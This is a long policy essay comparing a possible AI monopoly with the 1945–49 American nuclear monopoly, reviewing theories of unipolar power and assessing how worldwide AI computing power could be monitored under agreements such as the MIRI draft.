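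Other forecasts were closer. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, warned that a rival could catch up in three or four years. In July 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency judged that mid-1950 was the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 the most likely. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft picked up debris from the test a few days later, but a CIA memorandum of 20 September repeated the earlier dates. Truman announced the Soviet explosion on 23 September.

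### Calls for threats and for war

Groves wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said that if others proposed bombing the Soviet Union tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, the best-known name in this debate, changed his position over time. In *The Bomb and Civilization*, published on 18 August 1945, he predicted that the monopoly would not last long. He wanted an international authority with the sole right to make atomic bombs, but thought that neither Washington nor Moscow would agree to one. He wrote that a more imperialistic America could disarm every country except itself and its close allies by fighting one or two short wars. He called this "less desirable" than an international authority and expected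 American respect for justice to prevent it. Convergence Analysis overstates the essay by presenting this passage as Russell's strategy. According to a chronology by the Bertrand Russell Research Centre, he wrote privately on 1 September that preventive war was the only way to save the world, but that he would never advocate it.

By October Russell was less reluctant. In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, the philosopher David Blitz quotes an article in which Russell wanted an American-led confederation to press the Soviet Union to join, and held that war would be justified if it refused after time to reflect. Once Moscow had rejected the Baruch Plan, Russell wanted the plan's supporters to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted inspection. In a private letter of 5 May, Russell (1948) told an American correspondent, Walter Marseille, that he did not expect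 the Russians to yield without a war. He thought the war would be worthwhile even if it destroyed Western Europe.

Bertrand Russell made his most notorious statement at Westminster School in London in November 1948. He said there were three possibilities if Soviet policy did not change: war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, a far more destructive war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission and said the choice between the other two seemed clear to him. Newspapers reported that he had called for an attack. In *Lord Russell's Address*, a statement to *The Times*, Russell (1948) denied having urged immediate war. He said he had urged the democracies to be ready to use force and to make this clear to Moscow.

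Blitz accepts the denial. He distinguishes a call for immediate war from a threat of war that the other side can avert by complying, and notes that Russell also urged his audience to strengthen the Western alliance in the hope of deterring war. Perkins (1994) counts such a conditional threat as a form of advocating preventive war. Russell's public statements are plainly conditional. The condition matters less in his letter to Marseille, because he came close to recommending war when he expected the threat to fail and thought the resulting war worth fighting.

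Blitz also uses the ethicist R. M. Hare's argument that it can be right to threaten something that it would be wrong to do. If the threat works, nobody has to carry it out. But the target has to believe it. The Spectator (December 1947) explained that this would be difficult because a peaceable power's opponents would know it had scruples about using the bomb, whereas an aggressive power with the monopoly might well use it on anyone who resisted. The diplomat George Kennan warned that threats could also backfire by making it too damaging for the Soviet government to be seen to yield. He proposed patient containment of Soviet power instead, and Blitz faults Russell for never answering him.

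### Why Washington did not act

George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) treats American restraint as a puzzle, because the strategic case for stopping the Soviet bomb was easy to state. Part of the answer is military. Albert Einstein, whom Convergence Analysis quotes, observed that no military leader claimed to be able to force a Soviet surrender without a costly ground invasion. Even after victory, Americans would have had to rebuild Western Europe and police the Soviet Union for generations. The strategists Russell consulted said neither aircraft nor atomic bombs could stop the Red Army from reaching the English Channel. The Soviet threat to Western Europe in effect protected the Soviet Union until it had its own bomb.

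The same strategists advised waiting, saying that in a few years the West would be stronger and the Soviet Union would still have no bomb. The Soviet Union tested one less than sixteen months after Russell passed this advice on to Marseille. The advice was reasonable given the CIA's dates, but it meant that a forecast error of a few years left the United States no time to act. The American arsenal grew large only as the monopoly was ending.

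Moral objections mattered as well. Blitz quotes NSC-68, a government strategy paper of April 1950, which rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union because many Americans would find it repugnant and doubt that the war was just. It added that building a satisfactory international order afterwards would be hard, and that military victory would bring the United States little closer to winning the conflict of ideas. But NSC-68 also judged that atomic attacks alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender. Since the United States had both moral and military reasons for restraint, we can't tell from this episode what it would have done if it had expected to win easily.

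### Russell's three possibilities

Russell came to think that the world could not go on for long with several nuclear powers. In December 1947, according to N.Z.P.A.'s *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing Atomic War*, he called a ban on making atomic weapons futile and said that only a world authority with a complete monopoly of them could prevent atomic war. In his essay "The Future of Mankind", he predicted that before the end of the century, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would happen: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or the unification of the world under a single government that held all the major weapons.

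The forecast may date from 1948, before the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. *A Concise Bertrand Russell Bibliography* lists, in *The New Leader* of 6 March that year, an essay with the same title as the one containing the forecast. People often date the forecast to 1951. Hutchinson (2007), in *Index to Russell's Unpopular Essays*, gives that year for the American edition of the book that contains the essay, and 1950 for the London edition.

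None of Russell's three outcomes had happened by 2000. The United States and the Soviet Union coexisted as hostile nuclear powers for four decades, until the Soviet Union collapsed from within. In an April 1948 article, Russell had ranked a world divided into two blocs as the best of the outcomes he considered, but he thought it improbable because he did not trust Soviet talk of coexistence. His error is a reason to be cautious about the argument that rivalry in a dangerous technology must soon end in either catastrophe or one supreme power. It doesn't refute the argument, because the world came close to nuclear war at least once, over Cuba in 1962, and may have avoided it by luck.

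### How an AI monopoly would differ

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, likens the present to the years from August 1945 to August 1949, but admits the analogy is imperfect. Several differences would help an AI monopoly last longer than the nuclear one did.

AI may speed up AI research and so widen the leader's advantage, whereas a bomb does not help to design the next one. The first Soviet bomb changed the balance of power although the Americans had 170, because even a few bombs can destroy cities. A follower's first AGI would have a similar effect only if a few capable systems were enough to deter a leader with far more of them.

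The United States also knew little about what happened inside the Soviet Union. It had no satellites, did not know where all the important plants were, and learned of the 1949 test from radioactive dust in the air. A dominant state today could watch for large data centres from space, and its AI could search far more intelligence than human analysts can read. But software is harder to see than a reactor, and a forecast of a rival's progress could be as wrong as the CIA's was.

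A state dominant in AI might also need less force to stop a rival. Stopping the Soviet programme in 1948 would probably have required a world war and an occupation, whereas sabotaging a rival's data centres might stop an AI programme without either. But the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons during the American monopoly, while China and Russia have them now, so either would be a more dangerous opponent.

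Other differences would shorten an AI monopoly. Soviet engineers needed four years to build a bomb from the design Fuchs gave Moscow, but a spy who stole a trained AI model would need only the chips to run it. Convergence Analysis also notes that nuclear weapons have a single destructive purpose, whereas AI is useful for almost everything. Governments could ask physicists to keep the bomb secret without giving up much else, but they could hardly do the same with a technology that companies want to sell to hospitals and banks, especially as more people learn to use it with each sale.

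Recent leads in AI have been much shorter than four years. Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, is very good at finding security flaws in software. Ferguson reports that Anthropic expected open-source models, foreign programmes and others to match it within six to 18 months. He thinks OpenAI may have done so already.

The fear of losing control of the technology also has no close nuclear equivalent. Stalin wanted a bomb and had no need to fear that it would act on its own against him. A government that believed superintelligence might escape its control would have a self-interested reason to accept a ban, and more reason to stop a rival's project by force.

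Ferguson is more worried about what China might do in the meantime. He thinks the United States showed striking restraint in the late 1940s, but that President Xi Jinping may not want to rely on such restraint a second time. China could try to take control of the waters around Taiwan, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties there. That could let it cut off the supply of the world's most advanced chips, nearly all of which the company TSMC makes in Taiwan. The Soviet Union had no comparable way to cut off the American bomb programme. A monopoly on AI could therefore provoke a crisis before it gave the leading country any of the power its rivals feared.

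The United States had four years to decide whether to use its nuclear monopoly, and it let them pass without doing so. Ferguson reports that Anthropic wants American policy to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in AI by 2028. A president with that lead would have at most half as long as Truman had to decide whether to use it, though AI might also help governments decide faster.

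## Do international orders with one leading power last?

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, but American primacy has lasted much longer. No other state has matched the United States in military power since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and scholars of international relations have long argued about how long this can continue. Their theories concern unipolarity rather than dominance, but they are still useful here because they explain why leading powers lose their position. Advanced AI could change several of the premises of these theories.

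### Why other states might push back

In balance-of-power theory, anarchy gives states reason to fear any state that becomes much stronger than the rest, even if its current government is friendly. The think tank Defense Priorities (2024) distinguishes two responses: internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own capabilities, and external balancing, in which it forms alliances. Kenneth Waltz, the theory's best-known advocate, expected new great powers to restore a balance soon after the Cold War.

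Christopher Layne made the same prediction in his 1993 article "The Unipolar Illusion". He added that states grow at different speeds, so the leader's share of world power is always changing, and that competition makes other states copy whatever made the leader strong. He pointed to the new great powers that rose after 1660, when France led, and after 1860, when Britain led. He expected the world to have several great powers again between 2000 and 2010.

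The political scientist Nuno Monteiro does not think Layne's examples were unipolar. In *Unrest Assured*, he classes Louis XIV's France as one of several great powers and describes the period from 1816 to 1945 as multipolar. If he is right, the years since the Cold War are the only modern case of unipolarity, and Layne's evidence comes from multipolar systems.

In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne admitted that his prediction had been wrong and gave three reasons. Second-rank powers had reasons to side with the United States as well as to oppose it. Domestic problems held back Russia, China, Germany and Japan. It is also harder to balance against a state that already leads than against one that is still rising. Layne still thought the theory was sound, but accepted that it cannot predict how long a balance will take to form. The theory is therefore a poor guide to whether one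 state's dominance will last, since it cannot tell us how likely that dominance is to end in any particular decade.

Layne also thought that some states were already balancing in less obvious ways. He uses the term "economic prebalancing" for China's focus on closing the economic and technological gap before risking an arms build-up. This approach works only if the follower grows faster than the leader. If advances in AI speed up further AI research, a follower that waited would fall further behind, so the leader would face the most danger before it became dominant.

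### When the gap is too wide

In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, William Wohlforth (1999) argued that American primacy was durable and peaceful, and that the main threat to it was American withdrawal from world affairs. In his view, once the strongest state's share of power passes a certain threshold, balancing against it becomes too burdensome for other states.

A simple calculation shows how such a threshold could arise. Allies plan and command separately, and each hopes the others will contribute more, so an alliance delivers less than the combined strength of its members. Suppose it delivers 70%. To match a leader with 30% of the world's power, its members must hold 43%, so many states can stay out. To match a leader with 40%, they must hold 57%, which is nearly everyone else. If the leader holds more than about 41%, even an alliance of all the other states is weaker.

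Geography strengthens this argument in the case of the United States. The great coalitions of the past opposed France, Germany and the Soviet Union, whose armies were close to their neighbours. Two oceans separate the United States from the other major powers. If China arms itself to match the United States, it first alarms Japan and India, who may then align more closely with Washington.

AI could push the leader's share of power above the threshold, but that share matters less if a few states control something the leader can't replace. *AI and Grand Strategy*, an essay from the American think tank CSIS, points to foreign chipmaking expertise and to minerals. China controls 98% of the world's gallium supply and processes 90% of its rare earths. A coalition too weak to fight the leader might still cut off its supplies, at least until the leader found substitutes.

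Distance would also be less reassuring. A government in Delhi or Paris can tolerate a strong navy across an ocean more easily than foreign control over what may run in its own data centres.

### A test in older systems

*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) uses eight case studies from outside modern Europe, covering more than 2,000 years. A companion book edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) includes Assyria, the Greek cities and Persia, Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas and East Asia. For each system, the researchers asked whether states tried to balance against a rising power and whether their efforts kept it from becoming supreme.

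They found no general tendency towards balance and treated all eight systems as counterexamples. They argued that their choice of cases did not matter, because the theory is meant to hold everywhere and a single clear failure would refute it. This is a fair test of a universal law, but eight failures in eight chosen cases do not mean that balancing always fails. The project's wider survey of world history is a better guide to how often one power dominates, and it found that one power was supreme about half the time. Even that figure depends on where a historian draws the borders of each system.

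States failed to balance against the leader because they left the fighting to others, recognised the danger too late, or could not copy the reforms that had strengthened it. In ancient China, the state of Qin mobilised its people through reforms, used bribery and deception to keep its rivals divided, and conquered the last of them in 221 BCE. Where no power became supreme, it was often because the leading state could not govern what it conquered, or because new states entered the system from outside.

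Both limits could be weaker for a state that dominates AI. AI could help its government watch, tax and administer far more people than its officials could manage alone, and no undiscovered region remains from which a new great power could emerge. But the old cases show more about how states reach supremacy than about how long they keep it. Qin defeated every rival state and then fell to rebellions at home within fifteen years, while Rome's supremacy in the Mediterranean lasted for centuries. Both count as failures of balancing, although their chances of losing supremacy in any given year must have been very different.

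### The rising cost of leadership

In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin explains how a leading state can decline even without a hostile coalition. He argues that a state expands as long as the expected gains exceed the costs. Once it stops expanding, keeping its position becomes more expensive. Its allies leave it to pay for their defence, and its citizens want to spend more on themselves and invest less. The technology behind its success spreads, and other economies grow faster. Eventually the leader can no longer afford to maintain the order it built, and in the past a great war has usually decided which state would take its place.

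Small differences in growth can erase a state's lead within a few decades. A rival with 40% of the leader's output, growing at 5% a year against the leader's 2%, catches up in about 32 years. Rising leadership costs take longer to have an effect. If they start at 5% of the leader's output and grow by 4% a year while its economy grows by 3%, they reach 10% of output in about 72 years. If AI held cost growth to 1% a year, their share would fall from 5% to 2.5% in about 35 years.

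Projections that a rival will catch up with the leading power often fail because growth rates change. *Less is More*, published in The National Interest in the 1990s, argued that the United States could not prevent new great powers from emerging, and pointed to Japan, which was catching up with the United States. Japan's output was then about 70% of America's at market exchange rates, and is now less than 15%. The argument that uneven growth produces new great powers may still hold for China, but we can't tell from it which country will be the next challenger or whether a particular challenger will keep growing.

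The United States has also found it hard to control even a weak country. Its economy was more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's, yet it withdrew in 2021 after twenty years of war, and the Taliban returned to power. The United States was far stronger militarily, but the Taliban cared more about the outcome and were willing to suffer more for it.

AI might change this part of Gilpin's argument more than any other. CSIS expects machines to replace some soldiers and analysts, which could let a state shrink its military without losing combat power. Robots patrolling a city would also spare a democratic government many of the casualties that turn voters against an occupation. However, an AI-dominant state would have more to police than the United States does now. Cheaper enforcement would help it stay dominant only if the cost fell faster than the need for enforcement grew.

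### Durable but violent

Monteiro agrees with Wohlforth that unipolarity can last, but gives a different reason. He thinks rising powers have left the United States unchallenged because they already feel safe enough. In *We Can Never Study Merely One Thing*, Monteiro (2012) argues that nuclear weapons removed the need for a global balance of power, since a state with them can protect itself without matching the leader's conventional forces.

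*Theory of Unipolar Politics* (Monteiro, 2013) adds a second condition. The leader must allow other major powers to grow richer and must respect their security interests in their own regions. Monteiro argues that China did not balance against the United States because its small nuclear arsenal guaranteed its survival and American policy left its economy room to grow. If the leader tries to contain a rising power's growth, that power has more reason to build forces beyond what its immediate survival requires.

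These two explanations for China's restraint lead to opposite predictions about AI. If China held back because the gap was too wide, a wider gap should restrain it further. But if it held back because it felt safe, it would have strong reason to resist an American AI that threatened its nuclear deterrent. A ban on rival AI would also violate Monteiro's second condition, since AI may become the main source of economic growth.

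Recent events fit Monteiro's explanation somewhat better. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, and China's nuclear stockpile grew from roughly 300 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025. But the nuclear build-up began before the chip controls, and American missile defences or China's ambition could also explain it.

Monteiro disagrees with Wohlforth about whether an order with one leading power is peaceful. A small state that quarrels with the only great power has no other great power to protect it. It may try to arm itself in secret, ideally with nuclear weapons, and the great power may attack to stop it. Monteiro calls the small state's position "extreme self-help", and he supports his argument with a count of wars since 1816.

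| | 1816–1945, several great powers | 1946–1989, two | 1990–2011, one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of great-power years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| New wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |
| New wars per calendar year | 25% | 7% | 18% |

Monteiro relies on the first three rows. A "great-power year" is one year in the life of one great power, so a year with six great powers counts six times. The last row gives the same wars per calendar year. By that measure, wars involving a great power began more often before 1945 than after 1990. The unipolar figures also come from only four wars, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and all four reflect decisions by one country. These figures show that unipolarity can be violent, but not that it is more violent than the alternatives.

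Monteiro defines "major powers" as states that could plausibly avoid defeat in a defensive war against the leader, and calls the rest "minor powers". He counts all the nuclear-armed states besides the United States as major powers, even North Korea. If AI gave the leader a reliable way to defeat nuclear weapons, China and Russia would become minor powers, and their safest course might be to build a rival AI in secret. The leader would then have the same reason to attack China that it once had to attack Iraq. Monteiro does not claim that his theory extends this far. He writes that if one state could control how all the others behaved abroad, the system would no longer be unipolar and his theory would no longer apply.

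### American primacy since 1991

Whether the United States still leads by a wide margin depends on the measure. These figures for 2024 are approximate, and those for military spending come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

| Share of world total | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Output at market exchange rates | 26% | 17% |
| Output adjusted for local prices | 15% | 19% |
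| Military spending | 37% | 12% |

China's output at market exchange rates was about an eighth of America's in 2000 and nearly two-thirds in 2024. Around 2010, Monteiro put the American share of world military spending at close to half. The United States still spends far more on its military than China does, about $1 trillion against an estimated $314 billion, although China pays less for soldiers and equipment and may leave some spending out of its published budget.

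In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that the world is still unipolar. They accept that the United States has become less dominant over the past twenty years, but place it safely above China and far above every other country. They also find little of the balancing that marked earlier periods.

Layne sees the same period as a decline, which he attributes mainly to the shift of economic power towards Asia. He says political polarisation, the 2008 financial crisis and long wars in the Middle East and Afghanistan have made it worse. The exchange *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023) adds that a country needs only enough "good enough" technology to influence major international decisions. China had almost no computer industry in the late 1980s and is now a major producer of chips, so a better American arsenal might not decide a war between the two countries.

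The two sides emphasize different kinds of power. China cannot fight prolonged wars around the world as the United States can, which supports Brooks and Wohlforth. But it doesn't need that ability to resist foreign demands about its own AI industry. China's power to resist at home matters more to an attempt at AI dominance than its global reach does, and its gap with the United States looks much narrower in that respect.

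Thirty-five years of primacy are also weaker evidence of permanence than they seem. If an order had a constant 5% chance of ending each year, it would have only about a 17% chance of lasting that long. At 2% a year the chance is 49%, and at 0.1% it is 97%. The record is therefore evidence against very high rates, but we can hardly use it to tell an order that will last another fifty years from one that will last a thousand. If Layne is right, primacy may already be ending, and the record supports a higher rate.

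### One state's security and everyone else's

Many supporters of an American lead in AI expect it to make the world safer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in early 2025 that a temporary lead might become durable. Critics answer that a lead may protect one country without making the world safer, because it may frighten other countries, and a larger lead may provoke stronger resistance.

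Critics also doubt that a leading power can control much. At the height of its power in the 1990s, the United States withdrew from Somalia, did little about Russia's war in Chechnya, and could not prevent India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. Deciding how every country may use AI would require far more control. A state that found its influence insufficient might keep seeking more power until military threats were its only remaining tool.

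Defenders of an American lead can reply that in some of these episodes the United States lacked interest rather than power. Washington did not treat Somalia or Chechnya as vital, but it might treat a rival superintelligence as a threat to its survival. They can add that a world of equals is also dangerous, since several states in a close race may neglect safety. Wohlforth supports this second point by arguing that a leader with an overwhelming advantage can discourage security competition among the other major powers.

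The reply is weakest on India and Pakistan. American governments had opposed the spread of nuclear weapons for decades and imposed sanctions after the tests, but both countries kept their bombs. Wohlforth also qualified his own argument in an ISSF review of Monteiro's article. He accepted that a lead in power does not fully explain peace among the major powers, because the leader must also choose to provide security in the regions that matter most. G. John Ikenberry goes further, arguing that other states accepted American leadership largely because of the institutions through which Washington exercised it.

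Monteiro and CSIS both recommend restraint but mean different things by it. CSIS expects several centres of power in the coming decades and denies that China's pursuit of AI dominance is an existential threat. It wants the United States to invest at home, form looser economic partnerships and avoid distant wars. Monteiro would keep American forces engaged around the world and accept frequent small wars as a result, while letting other major powers grow, even if one eventually overtakes the American economy. He considers this the only strategy that can preserve American military primacy. A government that followed it could not also forbid other major powers to build advanced AI.

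## Could all the world's AI computing power be monitored?

A dominant state can stop a rival's AI programme only if it knows the programme exists, and the United States knew too little about the Soviet bomb programme. Software is easy to hide, but the largest AI projects need many thousands of specialised chips, which fill buildings and use as much electricity as a city. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) therefore treats monitoring computing power as one of the most promising ways to check what AI developers are doing. Governments could control where the chips go, or change their design so that they report or limit their own use.

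The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, considers arms control the wrong model for AI. It argues that inspectors can count missiles and enforce a cap on them, but AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete in it through compute, chip factories and talent. This is a strong objection to counting AI systems, since anyone who has a system can copy it. It is a weaker objection to counting chips, because the institute itself names compute and chip factories as means of competing. Talent, which it also names, is much harder to monitor.

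### Following the chips

Chips that haven't been made yet are the easiest to monitor, because only a few companies design them, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories make them. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, Washington and Beijing agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and monitoring begins at these factories. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a small part of the scenario, both governments would order the companies to supply only licensed customers and would send auditors to check.

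The next task is to keep track of each chip after it leaves the factory. Inspectors could visit data centres and check serial numbers. A trusted server could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip would sign with a secret key stored inside it. If the reply arrives within a hundredth of a second, the signals have travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, even at the speed of light, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. But someone who extracted the key could move the chip and leave a small device to answer in its place.

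Governments would also have to find the chips that companies have already sold. Sellers' records would lead them to most of these, but not to chips that changed hands illegally. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes that smugglers are probably taking large volumes of AI chips into China, and that existing laws make it hard to collect detailed data on the trade.

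Satellites can help monitor the largest sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if recent trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, about as much as nine large nuclear reactors produce. Nobody could hide a site that large. But developers are learning to train one model across many sites, and a site with a hundredth of that computing power would need only about 90 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories use. Some researchers therefore think tracking the chips themselves is more promising than looking for secret data centres.

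Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must check what runs on them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips. The operator commits to a record of its work that it cannot alter without leaving evidence. Inspectors then choose entries at random and test them on computers with no outside connection, for example by repeating the calculation and comparing the results. If 1% of the entries were false, a random sample of 300 would include at least one false entry about 95% of the time, however long the full record was, so sampling can keep inspection costs low.

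Inspectors also need to know what to look for. A simple rule might limit the total compute used to train a model, or the share of a data centre's work that is training rather than inference (running existing models). *A system overview* predicts that checking only such figures would not be enough. A developer could, for instance, stay within both limits while using its existing AI systems to automate research.

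These checks can show that declared chips do what their owners claim, but they can't rule out undeclared ones. For that, monitors would need to combine sales records, intelligence, data on electricity use and reports from whistleblowers. Some verification researchers propose six largely independent layers of checks, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. If each layer had only a 30% chance of exposing a violation, the six together would have an 88% chance. The combined chance would be lower if one trick or one corrupt official could defeat several layers.

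| Task | What exists now | What is still a design |
|---|---|---|
| Count new chips | Few designers and factories; sales records | Foreign auditors in every factory |
| Track them | Export licences; customer records | Location checks that rivals trust |
| Find data centres | Satellite images; intelligence | A complete list of sites, open to rivals |
| Check what runs | Operators' own logs | Taps and test computers that both sides trust |
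| Find covert programmes | Ordinary intelligence work | Inspections of suspicious sites on demand |

*Introducing Plan A* estimates that the technology to monitor data centres is one to two years away. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) finds workable ways to verify several kinds of agreement, and thinks research now would reduce the cost and the security worries. He is much less hopeful about detailed rules for mobile devices that contain AI, especially weapons, because the political obstacles are severe. Monitoring every data centre might therefore not reveal what AI an army's drones were running.

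### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has drafted an agreement that would limit the size of AI training runs, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes prohibiting runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

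The prohibition would be strict enough to have outlawed DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, each at least a hundred times over the limit. Companies could no longer train new frontier models, though people could keep using existing ones.

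Under a second rule, nobody could gather more computing power outside monitored facilities than 16 H100s provide. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each one performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them reach 10^22 FLOP in a week and 10^24 in about two years. The owner of a legal cluster could therefore train a small model without approval quite easily, but breaking the main prohibition would take much longer.

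Intelligence agencies and police in the member countries would pool their information to find chips, and could demand inspections of suspicious sites. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Their first job would be to tell whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Tamper-resistant features inside the chips might later reduce the need for visits.

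Scher and colleagues believe their system would be sufficient if governments adopted it today, but admit that better AI or new ways of developing AI could make the system less effective. They also accept that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist.

### How much compute could stay hidden?

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote *AI 2040*, estimates that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in big companies' large data centres (interview in 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, July 2026). Governments could declare those data centres to each other and largely ignore laptops and small servers. *Introducing Plan A* reports that, according to the same team, governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

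Both numbers are the team's estimates, and no government has tested them. They also depend on how many chips go missing before the system starts. In the interview, Kokotajlo worries that smuggling could leave even the Chinese government unsure where all its chips are.

The monitoring equipment would be cheap by the industry's standards. According to the summary of the interview, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. For the $200 billion supercomputer of 2030, that would be $200 million to $2 billion. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* guesses that the rules might raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year. Under a strict agreement, the lost benefits of AI that could not be built would outweigh these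 expenses.

The missing 1% or 1.5% is still a lot of computing power. In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, and 1% of that is two million. The scenario's covert Chinese programme has about 500,000, underneath a hydroelectric power station. That is far too few to compete with the rest of the world in 2029, but it might be enough some years later.

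### When a hidden cluster becomes large enough

As algorithms and training data improve, developers need less compute to produce an AI with a given capability. Suppose a capability now requires R times as much compute as a hidden cluster can supply, and the requirement falls by a factor of a each year. After t years it has fallen by a factor of aᵗ, so the hidden cluster can produce an AI with that capability once aᵗ = R, which takes ln(R)/ln(a) years.

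| Fall in required compute per year | R = 10 | R = 100 | R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 60x | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Better monitoring adds surprisingly little time. If inspectors cut the hidden cluster to a tenth of its size, R rises from 100 to 1,000, but at 3x a year the wait grows by only 2.1 years.

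The 3x rate comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the compute required for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval is equivalent to 1.8x to 5.3x a year, so for R = 100 the wait could be from less than three years to almost eight. The 6x rate comes from a 2025 paper in which Ho and other researchers used many benchmarks to place models on a common scale. This rate is also very uncertain, partly because many companies no longer disclose how much compute they use.

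The 60x rate is the least certain. It comes from an informal analysis in late 2025 by Aaron Scher, a co-author of the MIRI draft, of how quickly cheaper models match a capability after a leading model reaches it. Some of those models may have learned from the leading model's answers, or may do better on tests than in real work. The rate is more relevant to a covert programme that can use the dominant state's AI than to one that has to work alone.

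R is uncertain too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the United States has about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China about 15%. If China hid 1.5% of its share, the hidden cluster would have about 1/330 of the American total. But the United States would not use all its chips to train one model. If its largest training run used a tenth of them, R would be about 33, and at 3x a year the hidden cluster would be large enough in a little over three years. Its operators could shorten the wait by training for a year or two instead of a few months.

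The AI Futures Project is much more optimistic. *Introducing Plan A* calculates that a covert programme would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. The results differ mainly because the formula assumes that the covert team gets every improvement in algorithms without having to discover it. That is reasonable if the team is copying an AI that others have already built. But if nobody has built a superintelligence, the team must do the missing research itself, with few chips for experiments. In the scenario, the agreement also steers developers towards using more chips rather than better algorithms, which leaves less for a covert team to copy.

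In 80,000 Hours' interview, Kokotajlo also argues that anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the giant data centres to get there in a few months. If progress depends heavily on compute, covert programmes are slow and governments can control AI fairly easily. Otherwise, the open race is already more dangerous than the covert one. This is a good answer to people who object to monitoring but aren't worried about the race. It doesn't show that a dominant state can stay dominant, because reaching superintelligence first doesn't prevent a covert programme from reaching it later. Kokotajlo himself says that a hidden project could achieve a great deal over decades.

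Monitors can also find the programme before it succeeds. Suppose they have a 50% chance each year of finding any given covert programme. One that needs 4.2 years then has about a 5% chance of staying hidden long enough, while one that needs 1.1 years has about a 46% chance. If one such programme started every year, even the 5% chance would be far too high for an order meant to last a thousand years, for which the total risk must be no more than about 0.1% a year. To achieve this, the monitors would have to find 81% of covert programmes each year at the 3x rate, and 99.8% at the 60x rate. Later programmes would also start with better algorithms, so finding them in time would keep getting harder.

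### Slower research, lower limits or a larger lead

Slowing the improvement in algorithms would gain time by reducing a in the formula. The MIRI draft would prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the monitoring less reliable, much as governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. With R = 100, the formula gives 11 years if a is 1.5 and 25 years if a is 1.2. For the monitoring to last a century, the compute requirement could fall by a factor of no more than 1.05 a year. Even if the hidden cluster had only a millionth of the compute it needed, the limit would be 1.15.

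Research is also harder to monitor than chips, because a small experiment needs little hardware and two people can share an idea in a conversation. *AI 2040* would require companies to publish how they train their AI, so that outsiders can notice dangerous work. In a discussion thread on the scenario, a critic objects that somebody will probably discover and publish an algorithm that can produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wants almost the opposite policy, with advanced work open only to researchers who have a security clearance, and points out that the United States has restricted sensitive radar research since the Second World War. One of the scenario's authors replies that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

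Another participant asks what would happen if American and Chinese officials jointly supervised secret research that produced a very efficient algorithm. Both governments would know it, and either could run it in secret. A single dominant state would avoid that problem by keeping the algorithm to itself, but only until somebody leaked it.

A sudden breakthrough of this kind may be unlikely. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that big jumps that work with far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare, despite years of searching. Another commenter, on *AI 2040*, estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If a small cluster could use only a tenth of a 3x annual gain, on a log scale, the compute it needs would fall by 1.12x a year, and R = 100 would last 42 years. But a covert programme with 500,000 chips is not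 small by the standards of a few years ago, so it could probably use many improvements that a university laboratory could not.

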